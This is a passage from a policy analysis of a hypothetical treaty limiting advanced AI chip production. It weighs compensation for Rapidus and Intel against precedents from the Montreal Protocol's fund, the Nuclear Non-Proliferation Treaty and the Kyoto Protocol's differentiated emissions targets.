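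A cap on AI accelerators alone would cost Rapidus much less, because the company could still make chips for cars and robots. If those chips earned $9,000 a wafer after running costs, compared with $15,000 for accelerators, a full plant would forgo $1.8 billion a year instead of $4.5 billion. These lower earnings are comparable to the higher running costs in the refrigerator example, so the Fund's method would suit them fairly well.

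The parties could instead pay back the money already invested. This would be easier to audit because it relies on invoices, not forecasts. At the exchange rate of early 2026, the ¥5 trillion that Rapidus needs to reach stable production is about $32 billion, several times what the Multilateral Fund approved in its first three decades. Rapidus had spent far less than that by the end of 2026, so an early settlement would cost less than a late one.

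### What Intel would lose

Intel's losses, like its baseline, would depend on how the parties define the cap. If they capped only accelerators, Intel could fill its factories with server processors, which it cannot currently make fast enough, so it would have little idle capacity to claim for. It would lose the chance to win accelerator customers and gain experience making their chips, but the Fund has no established way to price a business that a company has not yet entered.

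A freeze on all advanced wafers at the 2026 level would be more expensive, because Intel would have no quota to run the machines going into Fab 62 in Arizona. Intel could claim for depreciation, the wages of trained staff and any penalties it owed to customers or suppliers. The committee would have to subtract whatever Intel could save by moving the machines to its other plants or selling them.

A fund for chipmakers should not base Intel Foundry's compensation on lost profit. The division makes a loss, so it would receive nothing, yet stopping a plant would increase that loss because Intel would lose the sales and still have to pay the fixed costs. The same applies to Rapidus in its first years. However, some of Intel's losses have nothing to do with any treaty, and the donors would object to covering them.

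### Capacity that money does not replace

China and India could accept payment for closing CFC plants because other chemicals did the same job and their consumers still got refrigerators. Payment alone would not give Japan or the United States a domestic source of chips.

The parties could pay Rapidus to keep its plant idle but ready. A fund would have to cover maintenance, clean air, staff and enough test wafers to stop the process from falling behind. Japan would keep a plant it could use in an emergency. But Scher and colleagues fear a plant that is ready to start, because a state could leave the treaty and begin making AI chips at once. The other parties would therefore probably prefer to have the plant dismantled, as China agreed to do with its surplus HCFC lines.

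A small pilot line might be an acceptable compromise. Rapidus could run a few hundred wafers a month under inspection, keep its engineers in practice and sell the output within a fixed limit. The fund would pay for the rest of the plant. But the pilot line would supply very few chips in a crisis over Taiwan, so Japan would still need guaranteed deliveries from elsewhere.

### Who would pay for chip capacity

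Japan and the United States pay into the Multilateral Fund and have never received money from it. If a chip fund kept the rule that only developing countries can claim, neither Rapidus nor Intel would qualify. If it dropped that rule but kept the UN scale for contributions, then at the 2025–27 rates the United States would owe 22 per cent, China 20 per cent and Japan 7 per cent. China would owe about $900 million a year towards the $4.5 billion for Rapidus in the example.

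Taiwan would owe nothing because it is not a member of the United Nations, even though TSMC would gain more than anyone from a cap that kept competitors out. The formula that negotiators passed over in 1990 would fit better. If each producer paid in proportion to the accelerators it made, TSMC would bear most of the cost and pass some of it on to customers. The levy could come out of the higher prices the cap created. TSMC might prefer this to giving up quota, since it could keep its factories full while its rivals stayed closed.

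The United States could compensate Intel on its own, and as a shareholder it would recover a little of the money. The other parties would have no reason to help subsidize such a well-funded manufacturer. They might even want to limit the subsidy, because Intel could use generous compensation for one plant to cut the prices of chips made at another.

China would probably claim payments as well. A cut-off date late enough to include IIM-1 would also include the Chinese chip plants under construction by then. The Multilateral Fund has kept donors and recipients separate for more than three decades, but in a chip fund China could be both one of the largest contributors and the largest claimant.

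## Access in exchange for restraint under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

A guaranteed supply of chips might reassure Japan more than money would. The best-known bargain that exchanges access for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and in return they can get help with nuclear power, which relies on some of the same materials and knowledge as weapons do. The treaty entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties.

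### Two classes, fixed by a date

Under Article IX of the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states.

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
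|---|---|---|
| I and II | May not hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them | May not make or receive nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | No duty to accept safeguards | Must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material |
| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear energy, and a duty to share the technology | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | The same |

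Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Article III also bars all members from exporting such material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply.

A latecomer therefore gets access to peaceful nuclear technology but may not have any nuclear weapons. It cannot become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, however rich or trusted it becomes. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. France and China did not join until 1992, but they joined as nuclear-weapon states because that status depends on having tested a weapon before 1967, not on when a state signed. India does not qualify because it first tested a device in 1974.

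Changing the date would require amending the treaty. Under Article VIII, a majority of members must approve an amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's board. Any one of the five, or any of those board members, can therefore block an amendment that would recognize India as a nuclear-weapon state.

The NPT also differs from a production freeze in setting no limit on the five states' arsenals. The world's stockpile kept growing after 1970 and peaked in the mid-1980s at about 70,000 warheads.

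### India's objection and the promise to disarm

The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). India abstained, as the roll call published by the IAEA shows, and has never joined. Indian governments have argued that the treaty forbids new nuclear states while leaving the existing ones free to build more weapons. In 1998, after India's second round of tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid".

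The treaty's cutoff date had a practical purpose, since a later one would have given any state close to a bomb a reason to test it quickly. A late baseline likewise rewards a chipmaker for rushing out wafers. Non-nuclear states also gain from each other's restraint. Argentina and Brazil, for example, are each safer if the other has no bomb. India could not count on that benefit because its rival China already counted as a nuclear-weapon state.

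Article VI was supposed to make the inequality temporary. It requires every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. The nuclear-weapon states have generally read this as a duty to try. Christopher Ford, then an American official, argued in 2007 that the text requires sincere efforts to negotiate, but not that they succeed. The International Court of Justice had taken a stricter view in a non-binding 1996 opinion, holding that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

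Both sides have evidence. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the peak. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that for the first time since 1972 the two countries have no agreed limits, and that none of the treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to comply with Article VI.

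The non-nuclear states gave up much of their leverage in 1995, when the treaty's members extended it indefinitely. Article X had set an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. In return for the extension, the non-nuclear states got a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Later review conferences added 13 disarmament steps in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010, according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026). By then the nuclear states could neglect such promises without risking the treaty's expiry.

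The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document, and so did the one held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The immediate cause in 2026 was a dispute over Iran. The United States insisted on stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, while Iran objected to that statement and to the removal of text condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities (Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

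States also disagreed about disarmament. Many non-nuclear states wanted commitments with dates, while some nuclear states replied that international tensions made progress difficult, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. The United States criticised China's build-up, and China answered that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) contrasts these divisions among the five nuclear-weapon states with 2022, when Russia alone blocked agreement.

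Yet Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. An early version stated that the treaty's indefinite extension did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The final version omitted that principle, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty remains in force, and its next review is due in 2031.

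Japan could learn from the 1995 decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely if it ever had to accept a chip treaty with two classes of producer. With a fixed term, Japan could refuse to renew the treaty if the established producers had not made room for Rapidus. It would have much less leverage under an indefinite treaty with a promise to negotiate.

### Fuel plants as the nearest thing to chip factories

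States that want nuclear power do not need to make their own fuel. Most reactors run on uranium that is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, the fissile isotope, compared with 0.7 per cent in nature. Enrichment plants raise that share, and the same machines can raise it to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used fuel, which can then go into new fuel or into bombs.

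A state with either kind of plant would need much less time to build a weapon if it left the NPT. The MIRI draft restricts sales of chipmaking equipment for the same reason.

Article IV gives all members the right to produce nuclear energy for peaceful purposes but does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Iran and many developing countries argue that the right includes both, while the United States has never accepted a general right to either. In practice, whether a state could enrich or reprocess has depended on its suppliers, its allies and when it built its plant.

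**Japan** obtained US consent to reprocess used nuclear fuel because it had a plant ready. It had built the plant at Tokai with French help in the 1970s, but it needed US consent because the fuel came from the United States. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States became much more reluctant to give such consent, and in 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration objected to opening Tokai. That September, the United States agreed to let Japan reprocess up to 99 tonnes of used fuel over two years, and Japan agreed to postpone a related plutonium plant.

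They extended this arrangement several times. In 1988 a new agreement gave Japan advance consent for 30 years, so it no longer had to ask for each batch. The agreement renewed automatically in 2018, and either side can now end it with six months' notice. Japan also has its own enrichment plant.

Even with this consent, Japan does not have a working reprocessing industry on the scale it planned. Construction of a much larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997. In 2024 its owner postponed completion for the 27th time. Japan owns about 44 tonnes of plutonium, most of it in Britain and France, which reprocessed Japanese fuel. Permission to operate a difficult plant is of little use until the plant works, and Rapidus may face the same problem.

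**South Korea** asked at about the same time but had no plant. It tried to buy one from France, but American pressure forced it to drop the purchase in 1976. Washington suspected, with good reason, that the South Korean government wanted a weapon. South Korea now has one of the world's largest nuclear power industries, imports its enriched uranium and is running out of room for used fuel. A 2015 agreement with the United States allowed some research and set up a commission to consider further requests, but did not give South Korea the advance consent that Japan has.

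In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and promised to work on ways to obtain their fuel (The Korea Times, *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action*, 2026). The fact sheet was part of a wider deal in which South Korea promised $350 billion of investment and received lower American tariffs.

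Progress since then has been slow. Formal negotiations opened in Seoul in June 2026 (Park, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, 2026). The governments planned a second round for July but had not set a date by 1 October (The Korea Times, *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement*, 2026). At the end of October a South Korean presidential official said the talks were still on hold. An American official in Seoul saw opportunities to cooperate on both technologies but said "there are a lot of issues" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*). South Korea still needs American consent under the existing rule.

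South Koreans compare their treatment with that of other American partners, most obviously Japan. In July 2026, The Korea Times' editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* complained that Washington was willing to let Saudi Arabia pursue enrichment. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, gave up both enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States. A South Korean company then built it four reactors, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity.

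India received the largest exception without joining the treaty. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, decided to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India refused because this would have meant giving up its weapons programme. In September 2008 the group exempted it at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India.

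India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place the civilian plants under safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It could then import uranium for reactors that had been running well below capacity. It kept its weapons and could save its own uranium for them.

India's exemption created problems for the other suppliers. NPT members had given up nuclear weapons in return for access to nuclear technology, and India now received that access while keeping its weapons. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it, but China still sold it more reactors, which China said were covered by an older contract. If a chip treaty made an exception for Rapidus because Japan was an American ally, China could demand one for a partner of its own.

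### Does access buy restraint?

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes or build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Its statistical analysis covers more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Cheap nuclear power is supposed to make states less interested in nuclear weapons, or at least to reward those that give them up, but Fuhrmann argues that civilian projects also train scientists and provide equipment that a government can later use for weapons. India made its 1974 device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

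The correlation does not prove that the help caused the weapons programmes, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that states with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes add technical skill, but they also attract scrutiny and make sanctions more painful for states that depend on imported fuel.

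In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined whether states that received technical help from the IAEA were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This help ranges from cancer treatment and crop research to work on nuclear fuel. States that received fuel-related help were more likely to pursue weapons, but Brown and Kaplow found no such pattern for the other kinds of help. This suggests that a treaty should reward restraint with something that does not help the recipient make the restricted good.

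Finished AI chips would pass that test better than chipmaking equipment, because a state cannot learn to run a chip plant by installing chips in a data centre. But if a treaty were meant to limit dangerous AI systems, the chips themselves would be the risky good, much as enriched uranium is, and states would want to control what recipients did with them.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman doubt that the exchange was the main reason the treaty worked. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), they used a formal model and historical evidence to argue that the treaty rested on collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each superpower feared nuclear weapons in the hands of the other's allies, so each had a reason to restrain its own allies if the other did the same. Both could also pressure smaller states.

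South Korea's cancelled purchase in 1976 fits this account well, since American pressure stopped it. The account is harder to apply to states that joined under little pressure, but most of them had shown no interest in a bomb. The two explanations are compatible, because access to reactors may have made it easier for governments to accept a decision that the superpowers had largely made for them.

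If Coe and Vaynman are right, a chip treaty would depend mainly on whether the United States and China each agreed to hold back producers on their own side. Japan relies on the United States for its defence, so Washington could press it to stop Rapidus whether or not the treaty offered it chips. Japan would then have reason to resent the treaty, and would comply only as long as Washington kept up the pressure.

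### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, adapts the NPT to chips by proposing a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that failed to regulate the training of advanced AI systems. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set the standards and check compliance. A state that lost access could regain it by meeting the standards.

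He suggests building the agreement in four steps:

1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, and auditors make random checks, so that members know who is responsible if a chip disappears.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips. One such feature would require a regularly renewed digital certificate, without which the chip would slow down or stop.
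4. Members withhold chips from states outside the agency's system.

Belfield argues that chips suit such a system better than nuclear goods. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, so the controls would not affect most of the industry.

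The agreement differs from the NPT in what it requires of states that want access. They would have to regulate AI training, but they would not have to give up chip factories, and the agreement would not cap production. Rapidus could therefore open its plant. Japan would also be one of the privileged states, because Belfield names it as a supplier alongside the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It has that position because of its chipmaking materials and equipment, not because it makes advanced chips.

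Belfield acknowledges that critics could accuse the agreement of dividing the world unfairly, as they do the NPT. It could also encourage smuggling and lead excluded states to build their own supply chains. He considers rival supply chains a distant risk because they would take years, if not decades, to build. Export controls already create the same incentives, and they offer China no way to regain access.

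Certification would give a state permission to buy chips but no assurance that anyone would sell them. Advanced chips are often scarce, and a certified state could still have to wait behind other buyers. A supply guarantee would have to specify quantities, prices and who had to deliver.

### Guaranteed chips instead of a factory

The nuclear industry has tried guarantees of this kind. The IAEA owns a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large reactor. It received the first delivery in 2019, after donors had pledged $150 million. A member that complies with IAEA safeguards can buy from the reserve if a political dispute cuts off its normal supply. Buyers do not have to give up the right to enrich uranium themselves, because developing countries rejected that condition.

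A similar reserve of chips would lose its value quickly. Enriched uranium remains usable for decades, but Belfield points out that new AI chips overtake old ones within years or even months. He counts this as an advantage for enforcement, since a state could not stockpile enough chips to ignore a later ban. But a state relying on a reserve would be left with outdated chips, so the guarantors would have to promise it a share of each year's production.

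They could promise computing capacity instead, by reserving part of a foreign data centre for the recipient. That would be cheaper for the recipient and easier for inspectors to monitor, but the host could cut off access at once. Delivered chips would normally keep working after a dispute, but if they had the certificate feature in Belfield's third step, whoever issued the certificates could switch them off too.

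States without chip plants might still accept such an offer. The United Arab Emirates wanted electricity, and it agreed not to build fuel plants that it did not need. A country that wants AI services could make the same calculation about chip factories, which cost tens of billions of dollars and may never find customers. It would give up little and might get chips sooner than on the open market.

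Japan's position is different because it has already committed trillions of yen to Rapidus's plant. The planned 25,000 wafers a month could produce about 7.5 million accelerators a year, assuming, for illustration, that every wafer went to accelerators and yielded 25 of them. If Japanese data centres needed 500,000 a year, a guarantee of that many would meet the country's needs but replace only 7 per cent of the plant's potential output. It would not give Japan the engineers, suppliers and export business it also hopes to gain.

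The guarantee might also fail in the crisis that worries Japan most. Suppose producer A, which makes 90 of the world's 100 units, is in Taiwan, and the treaty guarantees C five units a year. In normal times A could deliver them easily. If a war closed A's factories, B would have to give C half of its ten units while everyone else was short too, and B's government would face great pressure to keep them at home. Fuel guarantees are more credible because enrichment companies in Europe, Russia and China could replace one another, at least technically.

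A country can lose access to foreign supply when relations break down, as Iran did. In the 1970s it bought an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif, a French-based enrichment plant, which entitled it to a share of the output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran and France quarrelled over payments and deliveries, and Iran never received any enriched uranium. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich at home. Japan has far better relations with its likely chip suppliers, but it is building the chipmaker Rapidus partly to avoid relying on them.

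Japan would also gain less from other countries' restraint on chips than NPT members gain from each other's restraint on nuclear weapons. Japan is safer because South Korea has no nuclear weapons. An agreement by South Korea or India not to build advanced chip plants would give Japan no comparable security, and would leave it with fewer alternative suppliers if Taiwan's factories closed.

The Tokai compromise would suit Rapidus better than a supply guarantee. The treaty's leading members could let the company make a limited number of accelerators for two years under inspection, extend the permission if it complied, and eventually give consent for several decades. Lenders would dislike the first stage, because two years is short for a plant that takes many years to pay for itself. Japan would also have to obtain consent early. It could bargain over Tokai because the reprocessing plant was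 already finished, while South Korea has spent half a century asking for permission to build one.

### Intel in a privileged state

An NPT for chip production would probably assign privileges to states, as the original does. The parties might define a chip-producing state as one where a plant had made advanced AI accelerators in commercial quantities before 1 January 2027. The United States would qualify even without Intel, because TSMC's Arizona plant began making wafers for Nvidia's accelerators in 2025. Taiwan would qualify if the parties treated it as a separate territory, and China would probably qualify through the chips that its largest foundry, SMIC, makes for Huawei. Japan would not qualify, because neither Rapidus nor TSMC's Kumamoto site would have made any accelerators by then.

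Intel would therefore be a latecomer in a privileged country. If the treaty copied the NPT closely and set no limits on privileged countries, Intel could build as many accelerators as it liked. It would need no exception or supply guarantee, and the ban on new producing states would protect it from competition from Rapidus.

Intel would do less well under a treaty that also capped each privileged state's output, because it would have to share the American quota with TSMC's Arizona plant, which already has the customers Intel wants. But Intel would still be better placed than Rapidus. The US government, which owns shares in Intel, would decide how to divide the quota, whereas Rapidus would need permission from several governments to make any accelerators.

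## Differentiated targets in the climate treaties

The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus would need fewer permissions if Japan and its allies held one quota together and divided it among themselves. The European Union did this with greenhouse gases under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. It promised a joint cut of 8 per cent, but Portugal could raise its emissions by 27 per cent because Germany and others agreed to cut theirs by more than 8 per cent. Kyoto also exempted developing countries from targets altogether, which caused far more trouble than the EU's arrangement.

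### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Both arrangements go back to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992. Under Article 3 of the *Full Text of the Convention*, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. The developed countries and the former communist economies of Europe, listed in Annex I, were to aim to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000. According to the United Nations University, this aim was voluntary because the United States opposed the firm target that most governments wanted. The richest countries, listed in Annex II, also had to provide "new and additional" money for developing countries.

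Supporters of the principle cite past emissions, ability to pay and the need to develop. The Convention's preamble attributes the largest share of past and current emissions to developed countries. Those countries can also best afford to cut emissions, while poor countries need more energy to escape poverty. In 1990 the average American was responsible for about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the average Indian for less than one.

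In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), Eric Posner and David Weisbach object to the argument from past emissions because many of the people who caused those emissions are dead, and most did not know they were doing harm. The philosopher Henry Shue had already answered the point about ignorance in 1999, arguing that it is a reason not to punish people, but that we often hold them responsible for damage they did not foresee. The emitters' descendants also still benefit from the wealth that the emissions helped to create. The objection has weakened with time, because more than 40 per cent of the carbon dioxide people have released since 1850 dates from 1990 or later, when governments knew about the danger.

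Another objection is that classifying whole countries is too crude, since a rich family in Delhi may emit more than a poor one in Detroit. Defenders reply that a treaty binds states, and each government can decide who bears the burden at home. This reply does not address countries that are rich as a whole, such as Singapore and Qatar, which the Convention puts in the same class as Bangladesh.

The practical objection is that a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from, so rising emissions in exempt countries can cancel cuts elsewhere. Defenders answer that developed countries were supposed to make cuts first and the others were supposed to follow. But the Convention sets no date or income level at which the others must do so.

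### Three kinds of leniency in Kyoto

In 1995 the parties concluded that the voluntary aim was inadequate, and two years later they adopted binding limits for 2008–12 in Kyoto. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 25 April 2002* (2002) reproduces the Protocol, which sets each country's limit by this formula:

five-year limit = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

Point Carbon's *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012), a study by carbon-market analysts, gives the example of a country that emitted 100,000 tonnes in its base year and had a target of 90 per cent. Over the five-year commitment period, it would get 450,000 tradable allowances, one for each tonne. The formula is a form of grandfathering. The actual targets ranged only from 92 to 110 per cent, so a country's past emissions affected its allocation much more than its percentage did.

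Developing countries had no emissions limit. Article 10 reaffirmed their general duties, such as reporting emissions and planning to reduce them, "without introducing any new commitments". They could earn credits for cuts through the Clean Development Mechanism.

Three rich countries could emit more than in 1990: Iceland (110 per cent of its 1990 level), Australia (108 per cent) and Norway (101 per cent). Iceland and Norway already got nearly all their electricity from renewable sources, so they had few cheap cuts left to make. Australia depended heavily on coal and argued that cuts would cost it more than most countries.

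Australia gained even more from a sentence that let countries where land-use change had been a net source of emissions in 1990 add those emissions to their baseline. Australian farmers cleared a lot of forest in 1990 but were clearing much less by 1997. Land clearing made up about a quarter of Australia's baseline, so the country received allowances for emissions it had largely stopped producing.

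Iceland obtained another concession in 2001, because a single aluminium smelter could push such a small country over its limit. The parties let very small emitters exclude from their totals the process emissions of large new plants that ran on renewable energy. Each country could exclude up to 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, almost half of Iceland's baseline. Only countries responsible for less than 0.05 per cent of developed countries' 1990 emissions qualified, so no large economy could use the exception.

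Former communist countries could choose a base year from before their economies began to collapse, instead of 1990. Bulgaria and Poland chose 1988, Romania 1989, Slovenia 1986 and Hungary the average of 1985–87. Poland's choice raised its baseline from 486 million to 587 million tonnes, according to the European Commission's *Progress towards achieving the Kyoto objectives* (2007). Its target was 94 per cent of the baseline, so it could emit 552 million tonnes a year instead of 457 million. In 2005 it emitted only 399 million, below even the limit that a 1990 baseline would have set.

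### How the European Union divided its target

Article 4 of the Protocol lets a group of countries meet their targets together. Each of the EU's 15 members at the time had an official target of 92 per cent. In June 1998 their governments replaced these with national targets that added up to the same total. The governments took account of expected economic growth, energy sources and industrial structure. The European Commission describes the new targets as tailored to each country's relative wealth.

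Researchers at Utrecht University had given the negotiators a method called Triptych as a starting point. It treated power stations, heavy industry and the rest of the economy separately. Heavy industry could grow if it became more efficient, while emissions from homes, transport and small businesses would move towards an equal level per person. Governments then bargained over the results. A provisional deal in March 1997 would have let Portugal raise its emissions by 40 per cent and Greece by 30 per cent, but the final figures were 27 and 25 per cent.

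The table applies the final targets to the base-year emissions that the Commission published in 2007. Figures are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights each gas by its warming effect.

| Member state | Base-year emissions | Target (per cent of base year) | Change allowed or required per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 60.9 | 127 | +16.4 |
| Greece | 111.1 | 125 | +27.8 |
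| Spain | 289.4 | 115 | +43.4 |
| Ireland | 55.8 | 113 | +7.3 |
| Sweden | 72.3 | 104 | +2.9 |
| France and Finland | 635.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Germany | 1,232.5 | 79 | −258.8 |
| United Kingdom | 779.9 | 87.5 | −97.5 |
| Luxembourg | 12.7 | 72 | −3.6 |
| Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, Netherlands | 1,029.3 | 79 to 94 | −82.5 |
| All 15 | 4,278.8 | 92 | −344.6 |

Five countries were allowed to increase their emissions by a total of 98 million tonnes a year. To still meet the joint target, eight others had to cut 442 million tonnes instead of 345 million, which raised their average cut from about 11 to 14.5 per cent. More than a fifth of their cuts therefore went to offsetting the increases allowed to the other five.

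Germany and Britain made four-fifths of the cuts, and could do so fairly cheaply because East German industry had collapsed after reunification in 1990 and British power companies were replacing coal with gas for commercial reasons. Luxembourg accepted the deepest percentage cut while its steel industry was switching from blast furnaces to electric ones. By 2005 its emissions had risen back to the base-year level, and it then planned to meet its target mainly by buying credits abroad.

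The growth allowances were too small for some of the countries that received them. Spain was allowed a 15 per cent increase in emissions, but by 2005 its emissions had risen by 52 per cent. It was 108 million tonnes over its annual limit, which was more than the total increase allowed to all five countries with growth allowances. Ireland and Portugal were also well above their limits, while Greece was almost exactly at its limit.

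The EU and its members nevertheless met their commitments for 2008–12, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The recession that began in 2008 helped, and countries could buy credits to cover emissions above their targets. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that nine of the 36 countries that took full part, including Spain and Luxembourg, exceeded their targets and had to buy credits.

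Article 4 also protected countries outside the group. The members could not change the division during the five years. If they missed the joint total, each would be responsible, together with the EU, for its own limit. Countries that joined the EU later stayed outside the arrangement, so the original 15 could not cover excess emissions simply by adding Poland's unused allowances to the joint total.

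### The Senate's 95–0 vote

On 25 July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference ended, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any agreement that set new emissions limits for developed countries unless developing countries also had to limit or reduce emissions in the same period, and any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

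The exemption for developing countries may not have been the only obstacle. The United States had a target of 93 per cent while its emissions were rising, so compliance would have been expensive even if China had accepted a limit. But senators who disagreed about almost everything else in climate policy united against the exemption, because they could present it as an unfair advantage for foreign competitors.

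The American refusal also strengthened Russia's position. The Protocol could take effect only when countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of Annex I's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent and Russia for about 17, so the other countries could not reach the threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, and the Protocol took effect the following February.

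### Surplus allowances in Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine had targets of 100 per cent of their 1990 emissions. Their industries had shrunk so much after the collapse of the Soviet Union that both were far below this level when they agreed to it. Negotiators called the unused allowances "hot air", because a country could sell them without doing anything to reduce emissions.

Point Carbon estimated in 2012 that Russia would have 5.9 billion tonnes of spare allowances for the five-year period and Ukraine 2.6 billion. Russia's surplus alone equalled almost 17 months of emissions from the 15 EU countries. Point Carbon put the total surplus across all countries at about 13.1 billion tonnes and the total shortfall at only 11.5 million, not counting Canada, which had withdrawn. CDM Watch, a group critical of carbon credits, commissioned the estimate, but Shishlov and colleagues later used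 final data and also found a very large surplus. They calculated that the parties emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined limit, and put hot air at 2.2 billion.

Few of these allowances were traded. Point Carbon counted 56 deals covering 314 million tonnes. The price fell from €4–15 a tonne in 2008–11 to less than €2 in mid-2012. Demand would have been higher if the United States had taken part. Shishlov and colleagues estimated that American and Canadian participation would have reduced the parties' overachievement by about 1 billion tonnes a year.

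The surplus could also weaken later limits, because Article 3(13) let countries carry unused allowances forward. In Doha in 2012, the parties restricted the use of these carried-over allowances in the second period, 2013–20. They also agreed to cancel any new allowances that exceeded a country's average emissions in 2008–10. This stopped countries from receiving another surplus based on Soviet-era emissions, but Russia had already refused to accept a second target.

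### Emissions that moved to countries without limits

When a country limits emissions, companies may move production to countries without limits or lose business to competitors there. Economists call the resulting rise in emissions abroad carbon leakage. To test whether the Kyoto Protocol had caused leakage, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) measured the carbon dioxide released in making traded goods, including during earlier stages of production such as generating the electricity for a steelworks.

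Their data cover trade among 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade from the size of two economies and the cost of trading between them, and adapted it to the carbon in the goods. Countries that accepted limits might have differed from the others anyway, so they also controlled for year-to-year changes in each country's circumstances.

Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that a Kyoto limit raised the carbon embodied in a country's imports from countries without a limit by about 8 per cent, and the carbon intensity of those imports by about 3 per cent. They found robust evidence of leakage in at least five industries, including basic metals and paper, but not in textiles or wood products.

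The 8 per cent is an increase in the carbon content of certain imports, not the share of Kyoto's cuts that leaked abroad. The data end in 2007, a year before the limits applied, so the estimate reflects what governments and companies did in preparation. More worryingly, Felbermayr (2018) found that over the same period Kyoto had reduced emissions within the committed countries' borders but had no detectable effect on their carbon footprints, which include emissions from making the goods they import. On that evidence, their consumers caused as many emissions as before, with more of them abroad.

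### Lists that hardly changed

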